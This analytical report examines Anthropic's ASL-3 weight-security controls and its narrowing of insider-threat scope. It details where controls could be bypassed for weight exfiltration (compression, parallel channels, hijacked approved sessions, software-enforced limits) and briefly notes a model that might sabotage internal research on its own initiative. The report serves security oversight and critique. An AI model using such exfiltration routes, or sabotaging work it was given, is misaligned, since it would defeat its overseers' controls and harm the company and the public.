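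In the policy, Anthropic also said it expected 5% to 10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. As Stein-Perlman pointed out, Anthropic had said in May 2024 that the figure was already around 8%, so this expectation was not demanding.

The new wording was also narrower because it defined success as preventing theft of the model weights. In 2023 Anthropic had also committed to restrict knowledge of its training techniques to staff who needed it. That knowledge is harder to protect than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that an insight may be spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that some insights can leak in a brief conversation. RAND created a separate scale of five security levels for these insights.

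*Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* based the case for the change on what Anthropic had learned from a year of putting the policy into practice and on risk management in other high-consequence industries. Stating an outcome lets a security team replace a measure that turns out to be useless with a better one without rewriting the policy. It also directs attention to whether the defences work, since a company could complete every item on a list and still leave an obvious way in.

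Stein-Perlman at first found the new security standard too vague. He applied what he called the LeCun test, which asks whether the policy would be good enough if other companies adopted it, including ones less committed to its aims. He then changed his mind, because nobody knew in advance which defences would matter most and a binding list of them could waste resources. Another commenter argued that the most important thing was which attackers the company had to resist, and that the new text was clearer about this. Both thought the approach needed better provision for audits, and Stein-Perlman wanted strong auditing by outsiders.

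Others can check compliance with a fixed list. An auditor can find out fairly quickly whether two people must approve a copy of the weights, but "highly protected" is a matter of judgement. RAND warned that under flexible frameworks, companies can reach "wildly different conceptions" of adequate security. It considered this tolerable when a company mainly risks its own money, but a problem when a breach could harm society at large. RAND therefore made its own benchmarks fairly prescriptive, though it recognised that a rigid list can distract a company from its particular weaknesses.

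It is better to aim for the outcome, provided that someone independent decides whether the company has achieved it. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected independent experts to validate its threat models and test its defences, but their findings were to go to Anthropic's own management, which made the final decision.

The change of form also gave Anthropic a different way to loosen the standard. To give up multi-party controls under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to delete a named safeguard against insiders. From October 2024, it could lower the requirement by changing which attackers the standard covered, and in May 2025 it did so by rewriting a footnote.

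## The security controls Anthropic put in place

In its May 2025 activation report, Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls and highlighted four: limits on outbound data, a second person's approval for access to the model weights, a list of permitted software for staff devices, and stricter review of code changes. It described the outbound data limits as more experimental and said that many of its controls follow the practice of other security-conscious organisations.

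Anthropic chose its controls by working through the stages of a theft, from the first break-in (through an employee's laptop, a supplier's software, an office or a badly configured cloud server) to the copying of the weights. A thief must get through every stage, so Anthropic can still prevent the theft if its defences at one stage fail. An engineer who already works with the weights starts near the last stage and avoids most of these defences.

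### Limits on outbound data

Model weights are far larger than the text a model produces. Anthropic exploits this difference with what it calls egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. The limit works the same way against criminals, spies and employees.

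The time needed to steal a model is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave. A hypothetical model of 1 terabyte contains 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The last column of the table assumes that the thief first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time after compression to 250 gigabytes |
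|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

These sizes and limits are illustrative, because Anthropic did not publish the size of Claude Opus 4 or the limits it set. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's weights only as "multi-terabyte". A 3-terabyte model would take three times as long to copy as a 1-terabyte model.

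Slower copying gives the security team more time to notice a theft. A copy that takes a few hours at 1 gigabit per second would take three months at 1 megabit per second. Anthropic said in its announcement that unusual bandwidth use can reveal a theft in progress, and that its systems can then block the traffic. To set the limits, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems, which it said had already helped it detect and respond to intrusions.

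In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary". It expected them to become strict enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights unnoticed, even after breaking deeply into its systems. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a paper on catching thieves who hide weights in a model's ordinary output, overstates what Anthropic had claimed when it cites the company as using outbound limits as a form of strong guarantee.

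Anthropic's bandwidth limits must leave room for the model's answers, which it sells to customers. A service that sends its customers a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, needs an overall limit of at least 32 megabits per second. A thief who used all of that bandwidth could take 1 terabyte in just under three days, but would cut off every customer and be noticed. Using 1% of it would take about 290 days. The limit is therefore most useful if the company also knows what its normal traffic looks like.

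Compression can help both defenders and thieves. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that it helps defenders, because text generally compresses much better than weights. If the imaginary service compressed its text to a tenth of its size, it could lower its upload limit to 3.2 megabits per second, and a thief uploading at that rate would need 29 days to steal the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how compression could help thieves, who might compress the weights heavily, even if that made the model slightly worse, to make the theft much faster. The paper still counts strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences.

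A bandwidth limit also has to cover every way out. Ten connections capped at 1 megabit per second each can carry as much as one capped at 10, and someone who carries out a disk uses no bandwidth. Anthropic must also send the weights to the outside data centres that host its models. At 1 megabit per second that would take months, so it presumably keeps a faster route for approved copies, and a thief who could use that route would avoid the limit.

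*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), proposed guidance for the top level of RAND's scale, recommends enforcing the limit in hardware, so that it holds even if an attacker gets past the other defences undetected. Anthropic has described its own limits only as network-level restrictions. If software enforces them, an intruder who controls that software could raise them.

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on airgapped networks, which have no outside connection, and that the bandwidth limits were a step in that direction. In an update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one to two years.

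Anthropic did tighten its outbound rules in the meantime. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in April 2026, after Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. As a result, its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. Unlike a bandwidth limit, which caps how much data can leave, a default block restricts where data can go. The change suggests that for most of the first year of ASL-3, at least some clusters could open outside connections that nobody had specifically approved.

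### A second person's approval

The second control, two-party control, is a form of the multi-party approval that the 2023 policy called for. As Anthropic described it in 2025, an employee who needs access to the weights must prove their identity with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

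This rule mainly protects against the theft of an employee's account. A criminal who tricks an engineer into revealing a password still lacks the physical key. Even one who controls the engineer's computer has to convince a colleague that a request is genuine. The rule also makes monitoring easier, because fewer people have access at any moment and the security team can check each request.

The approver judges the stated reason and may never see what the employee does next. An engineer who asks for access to find out why a model loads slowly has a good reason, and a colleague who handles several such requests a week will probably approve it. The engineer could then try to copy the weights before the permission expires, or an intruder could take over the engineer's session.

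Anthropic's other controls narrow some of these gaps. By February 2026, it required anyone using a privileged cloud account to sign in again every hour. It also blocked attempts to operate on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, so a thief could not use stolen credentials from their own computers. Neither control does much to prevent misuse by an engineer working from an approved location during an approved session.

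Some accounts may be able to use the model weights without requesting approval, because the servers that answer customers need the weights constantly and nobody can approve each use. Anthropic's plans for people were stricter. Its *Frontier Model Security* (2023) described a design in which no person has persistent access to critical systems. In October 2024, Anthropic listed removing persistent, high-privilege access to the weights among its planned safeguards, though the list was non-binding.

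Yet Anthropic reported that its 2026 security effort had reduced the number of "human and automated accounts with standing access" to systems containing model weights or customer data. Some of those human accounts may have reached only customer data. Permission to use a server is also different from permission to read the weights on it, so the report does not prove that anyone was exempt from two-party control. But eleven months after the activation, some employees may still have been able to enter systems holding the weights without asking anyone. They would then have needed a flaw or a badly set permission to reach the weights themselves.

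### Approved software and reviewed code

Anthropic's third control, binary allowlisting, protects laptops and other staff devices by letting them run only programs that the company has approved. Ordinary antivirus software instead looks for programs that it recognises as harmful. If an employee opens an infected attachment, an allowlist should stop the malicious program from starting, even if no security firm has seen it before.

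In its 2025 activation report, Anthropic wrote that allowlisting, together with software that monitors devices for suspicious activity, blocks "less sophisticated malware". In February 2026 it made a broader claim, that allowlisting can block malware and unauthorised code regardless of how they arrive. The earlier description is more useful for judging what a skilled attacker could do, because such an attacker can often avoid running a new program by exploiting a flaw in an approved browser or feeding commands to an approved tool.

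Scripts are particularly hard to control in a company full of programmers. An allowlist may approve the program that runs Python code without checking each script an engineer runs with it, but blocking every new script would stop engineers from working. Anthropic has not explained how it handles this.

Allowlisting also does not block fake login pages, which run in an ordinary browser. Anthropic relies on hardware keys to protect against these pages, because each key works only with the website it is registered to. It also lets only approved, company-managed devices sign in to systems that contain weights, so an attacker with a stolen password cannot sign in from a computer that has no allowlist.

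The fourth control covers changes to code. An attacker who cannot reach the weights directly might alter a program that can, or add a flaw to the software that protects them. For code repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic began requiring extra reviews of some changes and assigning the most important parts to particular teams. Programmers must also sign their changes cryptographically, so others can verify whose key signed a change and detect later tampering.

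A signed change may still be unsafe, and an attacker who controls a programmer's computer may be able to use the programmer's key. Reviewers have to catch harmful changes, and they may miss a small flaw in a long and otherwise useful one. Anthropic also applied the additional reviews only to "some changes". To avoid slowing its engineers down, it used Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This gives people more time for the dangerous changes if someone has classified the files correctly, but an attacker would look for a file that seems routine and affects something important.

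Anthropic scans the outside software it depends on, verifies packages, and checks signatures when it builds its own programs. These measures can catch a package that has a known flaw or was altered on its way to Anthropic, but they are much less likely to catch harmful code that a supplier deliberately signs and delivers.

### How the controls constrain staff with access

Two-party control governs requests for access to the model weights. The footnote excluded employees who can make these requests from the insiders Anthropic had committed to stop, so the control applied to people outside that commitment.

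The other controls constrain these employees to different degrees. A limit on outbound data slows copying by an engineer as much as by a criminal. Code review makes it harder for one person to raise that limit or weaken the approval system unnoticed, as long as the change goes through a protected repository. Allowlisting probably constrains them least, because engineers who work with weights need approved tools that can move large files. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic also described using fake model weights, which could catch a dishonest employee because nobody has a legitimate reason to open them.

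Anthropic had to show that it was "highly protected" against the attackers in scope. Its controls might also have stopped an engineer with access, but without a commitment covering such insiders, Anthropic did not have to show that they would. If a tester playing such an engineer had gotten permission for an ordinary task and then copied the weights, Anthropic would have discovered a serious weakness. It could still have met the ASL-3 Security Standard, provided that outsiders could not use the same route.

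Anthropic needs most of these controls against stolen accounts anyway, so the measures most at risk are those that matter only when the thief is an employee, such as checking how employees use their legitimate access. Anthropic promised in its announcement to keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats", but gave no date or standard.

### What outsiders had checked

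Outside auditors had examined some of Anthropic's security by May 2025. The company held four certifications or attestations that required audits:

- SOC 2 Type 2, for which an auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time.
- CSA STAR Level 2, an outside assessment of cloud security.
- ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security.
- ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems.

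These are common ways for a technology company to show customers that it takes security seriously. They are evidence that Anthropic had working procedures and kept records of them. None tests whether a well-funded criminal group could steal a model's weights. A Type 2 audit also covers a past period, so it may not have included controls that Anthropic had only recently introduced.

Third-party audits of the company's initial design for its ASL-3 controls were more relevant. Anthropic reported that these audits had produced important suggestions for improvement, but did not name the auditors or publish their findings. A design audit can show that a system is missing two-party control that it needs, but not whether employees approve requests carelessly once the control is running.

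Anthropic's policy also called for plans to check whether the controls worked in practice, including by auditing a sample of them. Because the policy called only for plans, Anthropic could meet this part of the standard before anyone had carried out the audit. Anthropic wrote in its activation report that it would continue to engage third parties to review the effectiveness of its measures, but it reported no completed audit of how the full set of ASL-3 controls was operating.

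Anthropic also used penetration testers, specialists who attack a company's systems with its permission, and ran simulated attacks to find gaps in its controls. Such tests are better evidence than a certificate of whether a thief would succeed. But Anthropic published no results, such as how far the testers got or how long they took. Its 2024 plans had included simulated insider attacks. The activation report does not establish whether any tester began with an engineer's access to the weights, which would be the most informative test of the gap left by the footnote.

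Anthropic stated that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related roles, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% range that the policy expected. It cited no outside check of this figure. A year earlier, it had put the figure at around 8%. The drop does not necessarily mean that Anthropic cut its security team, because the rest of the company may have grown faster or Anthropic may have counted differently. It is also unclear from the percentage how many of these employees worked on protecting model weights.

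Anthropic also stated that the outside companies hosting its models must have equivalent controls, including multi-person code review, access approval, activity logs, penetration testing and protection against insiders. It published no evidence of how it checks that these companies comply.

Anthropic was fairly open about having exceptions to its controls. Its next tasks included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and better tracking of how quickly it closed them. It also planned to find and fix new risks faster, automate more of its checks and bring in outside experts more often. Every large organisation has exceptions, for instance because an old system cannot support a new rule. How much an exception matters depends on where it is. An unapproved program on a receptionist's laptop matters little, but a storage system exempt from the outbound limits could make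 those limits useless. Anthropic did not say how many exceptions it had or which controls they affected.

Later disclosures named more controls, but outsiders still can't fully assess them. In February 2026 Anthropic listed ten notable protections for its weights, including outbound limits, two-party control and allowlisting, but withheld some details about two-party control for public safety reasons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, found that the company's next report also listed ten controls, but redacted caveats on six of them without indicating which six. Anthropic has good reason not to publish instructions for getting around its defences, but outsiders can't tell whether those caveats concern minor technical details or a way for someone to take the weights.

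## Basic and sophisticated insiders: what the May 2025 revision changed

ASL-3 security covered theft by "internal employees" both before and after 14 May 2025, but the revision changed the footnote on those words. In version 2.1 of the policy, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 narrowed the promise to "basic insider risk" and widened the exclusion to all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

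Under the old footnote, Anthropic could exclude an insider only if that person was both highly sophisticated and under a government's control. The May revision made either condition sufficient. So an engineer who worked with the weights and stole them to sell, with no government involved, would have been covered in April 2025 but excluded by the end of May.

The wider exclusion of state-compromised insiders made much less difference, because the main text of both versions excluded state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic and gave insider compromise as an example of their methods. In version 2.1, the main text therefore excluded state-compromised insiders of ordinary ability, but the footnote apparently covered them. Version 2.2 removes this inconsistency by excluding them all.

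The phrase "most insider risk" was more demanding than it looks because it meant most of the risk, not most of the employees. If 50 of a company's 1,000 employees can reach the weights, those 50 probably account for most of the risk of insider theft, so the company cannot address most of the risk without covering them. But Anthropic never explained how it would measure the share, and it could have argued that a few engineers with unusually broad access fell outside it. The new footnote is more precise, but it excludes the people who could steal the weights most easily.

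Anthropic also made its promise of later improvement vaguer. In version 2.1 it committed to strengthening its insider protections as part of preparing for ASL-4, but in version 2.2 it referred only to "higher security levels".

On its policy updates page, Anthropic called version 2.2 "a minor revision, amending a footnote". It had also called the changes in version 2.1 minor, although they included a new weapons threshold, so the label is a poor guide to importance. On the same page, it accurately stated which insiders the revision excluded and linked to a marked-up copy of the policy. Its main reason, given in the changelog, was that the dangers ASL-3 is meant to address depend little on theft by these insiders.

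Read on its own, the main text of the policy still listed all employees among the attackers in scope. Anthropic's activation report was clearer. It replaced "internal employees" with "basic insiders" and excluded sophisticated insiders along with nation-state attackers.

### Access instead of skill

Anthropic defined a basic insider as one who lacks "persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights". A sophisticated insider has persistent access (a standing permission) or can request time-limited access, which expires, perhaps after an hour.

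Neither definition mentions skill. An engineer in their first week is a sophisticated insider if the job comes with the right to request access, while an expert hacker in the sales department without that right is a basic one. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that its controls primarily target "sophisticated non-state actors", this time using "sophisticated" in its ordinary sense to mean skilled outsiders. A reader who applied that sense to the footnote would wrongly think that Anthropic had excluded only a few highly skilled insiders, when it had excluded everyone with the right to request access.

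The two definitions also overlap in some cases and leave a gap in others. Someone who can request access but does not currently have it meets both, while someone who cannot request access but whose manager has arranged it for a week meets neither. Anthropic presumably meant the right to request access to be decisive, since otherwise an engineer who has to ask each time would move in and out of scope several times a day.

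"Access" must also mean authorised access. Otherwise, a salesperson who hacked into a server and left a way back in would count as a sophisticated insider because they had persistent access, and Anthropic's promise to stop basic insiders would no longer apply to them.

The policy does not specify which systems "process model weights". The phrase could cover only the few machines on which a person can open the files, or also every server that answers customers and every cluster on which researchers run experiments. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, criticised Anthropic's security in a post there, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025). In the discussion that followed, an Anthropic employee wrote that they had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves. Even after asking around,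 the employee was not sure why the footnote was worded differently.

### Where the line falls

The table applies both versions to six potential thieves, none of whom works for a government unless the table says so.

| Potential thief | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Office employee without access | Covered | Covered |
| Engineer who can request an hour's access | Covered | Excluded |
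| Researcher with access, bribed by a rival company | Covered | Probably excluded |
| Researcher bribed by a government | Excluded if highly sophisticated, otherwise unclear | Excluded |
| Contractor | Unclear | Unclear |
| Criminal using an engineer's stolen login | Covered | Probably covered |

Both versions required Anthropic to guard against office employees who try to gain more access than they were given. A recruiter, for example, may have a staff account, a company laptop and a building pass, and could borrow a colleague's unlocked computer or look for a badly configured server. Anthropic's activation report includes people who expand "legitimate but limited access" among the threats the company had planned for.

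Version 2.1 covered all employees, including an engineer who can request an hour's access. Version 2.2 excludes that engineer even when they have no access and would have to break in. Anthropic could therefore improve security by abolishing standing access, and these engineers would still be out of scope.

The excluded group also grows as Anthropic grants more people access. Under version 2.1, giving 100 more people access made the standard harder to meet, because Anthropic had to guard against 100 more employees with an easy route to the weights. Under version 2.2, those 100 people are out of scope as potential thieves, although criminals gain 100 more accounts to hijack. Nothing indicates that Anthropic widened access for this reason, and it has a commercial interest in keeping the group small. Still, a security standard should not require less protection against employees as more of them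 gain access.

Whether the policy covers a bribed researcher depends on the researcher's access and on who is paying. Both versions cover corporate espionage teams and any researcher without access whom they recruit. If the researcher has access, version 2.2 covers the team but excludes the researcher, and the policy has no rule for resolving that conflict. The footnote's exclusion probably applies, since the researcher does the copying. If so, Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage no longer covers bribing a researcher with access, which is one of the most obvious methods.

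Anthropic considered such cases in its planning. Its activation report includes coercing employees to assist in attacks in its list of physical threats, and does not limit this to employees without access. But including the threat in its planning is a weaker commitment than promising to be highly protected against it.

Version 2.2 excludes a researcher paid by a government from its scope, regardless of the researcher's access. This exclusion has little effect on everyday controls because Anthropic usually cannot know who is behind a theft. A locked server protects equally well against an insider paid by a criminal gang and one paid by a foreign intelligence agency. The exclusion matters more for measures aimed at spies, such as deeper background checks.

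Contractors are harder to classify because Anthropic never defined "insider". The main text refers to "internal employees", which strictly speaking excludes contractors. Habryka thought "insider" meant Anthropic's employees or, at most, its employees and contractors. Including contractors is sensible because Anthropic might otherwise have to protect itself against a contractor with access to the weights but not against an employee with the same access. If contractors are insiders, version 2.2 covers only those without access to the weights.

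According to The Next Web, Anthropic followed up a tip in April 2026 and found that a few contract workers at outside data-labelling firms had used a security flaw to get an API key, a credential for sending requests to its models. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. This access stayed open for several weeks, but nobody took any model weights.

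Anthropic had already replaced version 2.2 by then. Under version 2.2's definitions, these contractors would have been basic insiders, if the term includes vendors' staff, because they could use the models without entering the systems that hold the weights. The lack of a definition had also caused a larger dispute over the staff of the cloud companies that host Claude.

### How many people Anthropic excluded

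Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published the main early criticism of the revision the day after Claude Opus 4 was released. He wrote in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) that Anthropic had "quietly weakened" its requirements. He was not convinced that the change was minor, because outsiders did not know what fraction of employees could get the relevant access.

Greenblatt's rough guess was that the exclusion applied to anyone who could work with the weights other than through a restricted interface whose security Anthropic was very confident in. He thought this could be a large share of the staff.

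A researcher who fine-tunes Claude starts a cluster job that loads the weights, adjusts them and saves a new copy. The researcher may never open the weights file, but if they can run their own code on the cluster, that code may be able to read the weights and send them elsewhere. If they can only choose a dataset and a few settings from a menu, stealing the weights is much harder. The number of people with meaningful access therefore depends heavily on how Anthropic built its research tools.

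In October 2024, Anthropic planned to give researchers tools that work "without direct access to model weights" and to set permissions by role. If it finished this work by May 2025, the excluded group may have been fairly small. However, the plan was not binding, and the activation report mentions role-based permissions but not the new tools.

Published estimates of how many people the exclusion covers differ widely. Habryka wrote that he and the people he had asked understood it to cover roughly 50 to 100 people. He put the number at 2,000 to 3,000 under the Anthropic employee's reading, which also counted people at partner companies as insiders. The employee replied that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders covered and doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, but gave no total. Anthropic's changelog referred to a "relatively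 small number of employees who might be capable of model theft", which may be a smaller group than everyone who can request access.

The size of the group strongly affects the risk. Suppose each person has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt among *n* people is then 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, or about 0.7% for 75 people and 22% for 2,500. The 1 in 10,000 figure is an assumption, but for any similarly small chance, the larger group is about 30 times as likely to include someone who tries.

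Unless Anthropic says roughly how many people the May 2025 revision excluded from the insider-threat scope, nobody outside the company can tell whether they are a small team or much of the technical staff. Publishing a rounded number would not give thieves much help, since they would still not know whom to approach.

### Criminals who take over an insider's account

Greenblatt also argued that the revision might weaken protection against attackers the standard still covered. Hackers typically break into an insider's account and use its access. He doubted that, if the exclusion covered a large share of technical employees, Anthropic could be highly protected against organised cybercrime without meeting the old standard for insiders.

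The revision kept these criminals in scope, because a hacker who steals an engineer's password does not become an insider. Anthropic also listed credential theft among the threats its new controls addressed. Greenblatt objects that Anthropic may be unable to keep its promise about criminals without also restricting the engineers whose accounts they take over.

How far that is true depends on how completely the thief can impersonate the engineer. A criminal who has only a password lacks the engineer's laptop and physical security key, so Anthropic can stop the criminal without restraining the engineer. A criminal who controls the engineer's laptop during an approved session has got past both obstacles, and the only defences left are those that would also stop a dishonest engineer, such as limits on outbound data and checks on what people do with their access.

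In this second situation, the chance of a successful theft is *t* × *c*, where *t* is the chance that the criminal takes over an engineer's session and *c* is the chance that someone controlling such a session can copy the weights without being stopped. A dishonest engineer already has the session, so their chance of success is *c*.

Version 2.1 therefore required Anthropic to keep *c* low, whereas version 2.2 requires only that the product of *t* and *c* be low. Suppose *t* is 5% and *c* is 80%. A criminal then succeeds 4% of the time, which Anthropic might consider highly protected, but a dishonest engineer succeeds 80% of the time. If criminals improve and *t* rises to 40%, their chance of success rises to 32%. It would have been 4% if Anthropic had kept *c* at 10%.

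These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the old requirement gave Anthropic a second barrier in case criminals became better at taking over accounts. RAND's high estimate of how often crime syndicates succeed in tricking staff is a reason to want that barrier, although the estimate does not describe a company with Anthropic's defences.

The best reply to Greenblatt is that Anthropic narrowed a promise but did not announce that it was removing any controls. Engineers still needed a colleague's approval to reach the weights, their permission still expired, and Anthropic still monitored access and limited outbound data. In the later discussion of Habryka's post, the Anthropic employee pointed out that the company could still treat a theft as a security incident even if the thief was outside the scope of ASL-3, and that it has selfish reasons to vet people with access and keep the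 group small.

That makes a sudden collapse in security unlikely, but it does not replace the promise, because Anthropic could later relax controls that protect only against dishonest engineers and still meet the standard.

There is also a practical case for the narrower promise. When a reader asked why security would slow research, Greenblatt suggested measures such as having a randomly chosen colleague inspect all the code and commands whenever someone worked with the weights in a non-basic way, or cutting the office and data centre off from the internet. He accepted that security is hard and can hinder research, and thought the new standard was defensible for the weapons threshold but too weak for the AI research threshold.

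Version 2.1 may not have required measures that strict, since it committed Anthropic to protecting against "most insider risk", not every possible theft. Anthropic could have kept the old wording and excluded only the forms of insider theft that were too expensive to prevent. Instead, it excluded the whole group, so the standard no longer required the company to stop even an easy theft by an engineer with access.

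### The test that staff lost

Greenblatt's remaining objection is that the revision makes it harder for employees to check whether Anthropic is meeting its standard. Staff who know about security can judge Anthropic's by asking themselves how easily they could steal the weights. Under version 2.1, an engineer who realised they could copy the weights to a personal drive had good evidence that Anthropic was not meeting its standard. Version 2.2 does not require protection against that engineer, so the same discovery would reveal a weakness but not a breach of the standard.

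Anthropic's policy requires it to track and investigate reports of possible noncompliance and to update the board regularly on substantial cases. The company must also give staff a way to raise other concerns, including about the overall risk of its models, but the policy doesn't require it to investigate those concerns or report them to the board. An engineer could still warn the company about the personal drive, but Anthropic would no longer have to treat the warning as a report of possible noncompliance unless a basic insider or an outside attacker could also exploit the weakness.

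Employees without access can still apply the test to themselves, and the standard still covers them. But they know less about the systems that hold the weights, so they are less likely to notice a way in. Professional testers could make up for much of this loss by starting with an engineer's access and trying to take the weights. Version 2.2 did not require Anthropic to do this kind of testing or to fix what the testers found.

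## Anthropic's argument for excluding these insiders, premise by premise

Anthropic defended the narrower promise in the changelog at the end of version 2.2. It did not argue there that staff with access were trustworthy, or that stopping them would cost too much. Anthropic argued that the capabilities and dangers behind ASL-3 "do not warrant protection" against them. It gave one reason for the weapons threshold, CBRN-3, and another for the AI research threshold, AI R&D-4. Together they come to five premises:

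1. A CBRN-3 model is dangerous when large numbers of people can use it without safeguards.
2. A universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, is likelier than theft to give them that access.
3. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they do not significantly change the risk.
4. An AI R&D-4 model is dangerous because it might sabotage work inside the company on its own initiative.
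5. Sabotage of that kind generally does not depend on anyone stealing the weights.

Anthropic needs both the weapons case and the research case to succeed, because the same Security Standard serves both thresholds.

### Many users and single attackers

Very few people want to build a biological weapon, so the danger from an unguarded model depends heavily on how many people can use it. If one user in a million would try to build one, a jailbreak that ten million people can find would reach about ten such people. An engineer who copies the weights to a private computer gives access to one more person, who is almost certainly not a terrorist. This argument fits Anthropic's original worry about how many more people could cause mass harm.

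Eight days after the revision, however, Anthropic wrote in its activation report that theft of the model weights would give the "persistent and unfettered access" on which its weapons scenarios depended. On this account, an attack takes one determined person with extensive access. In its report on deployment safeguards, Anthropic also considered how a single attacker might get sustained help, and listed stealing the weights for private use as one of seven routes. In February 2026, Anthropic still listed weight security among its protections against chemical and biological weapons.

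The two accounts are compatible, because an attack needs one person with sustained access, and wider access makes it more likely that a would-be attacker has it. But the point about large numbers then supports excluding only a thief who keeps the model private and has no interest in weapons, not one who sells the model to an attacker or whose copy becomes public.

Greenblatt's objection concerns the second possibility. A thief may want the model for reasons unrelated to weapons, and those reasons grow stronger as models become more valuable. An engineer might sell the weights to a rival company, and someone there might post them online or lose them to a hacker. One theft could therefore give many people an unguarded model, which is the situation Anthropic had described as dangerous.

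Greenblatt added that the danger could grow as people found better ways to draw out a model's abilities, so someone using the same weights two years later might get more out of them. Anthropic had allowed for this elsewhere in the policy. Its tests of whether a model was safely below a threshold included a margin in case someone stole the model in the following months and got it to cross the threshold.

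### A leak compared with a jailbreak

Anthropic had good grounds for thinking a jailbreak was more likely than a theft. In May 2025, anyone could look up universal jailbreaks for most AI models that lacked classifiers, the separate filters that Anthropic added to Opus 4. Only a few leaks of closed models' weights were publicly known. But the comparison also depends on duration, and a leak lasts much longer than a jailbreak.

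Anthropic can usually respond to a jailbreak by retraining its classifiers. It reported that it could produce a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. In one test, training a classifier on variations of known attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Defending against more sophisticated attacks might take weeks or months.

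Retraining the classifiers does nothing about a leak, because a stolen copy of the model runs without them. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to its policy that a model might be unable to pass the company's tests against misuse if the weights were public.

A rough calculation shows how much this difference matters. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available at most one day in every five to ten, or 37 to 73 days a year. If a leaked model stays useful to attackers for three years, the expected days of access from one year's risk of a leak are 1,095 times the chance of a leak that year.

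| Source of unguarded access | Expected days of public access from one year's risk |
|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks, at Anthropic's expected rate | At most 37 to 73 |
| Leak with a 1% yearly chance | 11 |
| Leak with a 5% yearly chance | 55 |
| Leak with a 10% yearly chance | 110 |

The three years and the chances of a leak are assumptions. With these figures, jailbreaks are the larger problem unless the yearly chance of a leak exceeds roughly 3% to 7%. Anthropic's ranking is plausible, but a leak can be much less likely than a jailbreak and still cause as much exposure.

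Counting days also treats the two kinds of access as equally useful, but a leaked model would probably be more useful. Anthropic held a public challenge to get an earlier system with classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. On average, successful answers contained 4.8 of the details that Anthropic was looking for, compared with 7.0 from a model without safeguards. Participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, which may explain part of the gap. People using a leaked model would not have to get past the classifiers, and Anthropic could not monitor them.

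On the other hand, a leaked model is harder to use than a jailbreak. Weights that take up terabytes need expensive hardware, so most people would depend on someone else to run the model. Anthropic considered it unlikely that someone would steal the weights and release them widely, partly because it expected to notice the release and act to shut it down. That might work against a website that offers the model to the public, but it would be much less effective against private copies or a service in a country whose authorities would not cooperate.

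Anthropic's reasoning is also somewhat circular. The company judged theft unlikely because of the controls it had built to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, and it justified narrowing that standard partly by saying that theft was less likely than a jailbreak. This is legitimate only if theft remains unlikely under the narrower standard. Anthropic did not say in the changelog how likely an insider with access was to succeed.

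Anthropic also has more reason to worry about theft as it gets better at stopping jailbreaks. If jailbreaks were available only one day in a hundred, they would account for fewer than four days of exposure a year, and a leak with a 1% yearly chance would become the larger source.

Anthropic's own mistakes can also expose a model. During the eleven months when it ran contractors' conversations without the biological classifiers, roughly 50,000 people had unguarded access, according to The Next Web. They did not have to steal or jailbreak anything, and many of the vendors that supplied them could not have screened out people seeking biological weapons. The episode supports Anthropic's view that theft is not the most likely way for many people to get unguarded access. But the risk of theft adds to the other risks, and it is no smaller because another is larger.

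### How much a few employees add

The number of employees who could steal the weights matters because each is a separate source of risk. If each again has an assumed 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of attempting a theft, and every attempt succeeds and ends in publication, a group of 75 would add about 8 expected days of public access, well below Anthropic's upper estimate for jailbreaks. A group of 2,500 would add about 274 days, counting each theft separately. If only one theft in ten ended in publication, these figures would fall to less than 1 day and about 27 days.

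Anthropic's claim that these employees make little difference is therefore reasonable if the group is small, but doubtful if it includes much of the technical staff. A small group would also be easier to protect against, since reviewing what 75 people do with the weights takes far less work than reviewing what 2,500 do. Anthropic mentioned the lower risk from a small group, but not the reduced work of protecting against it.

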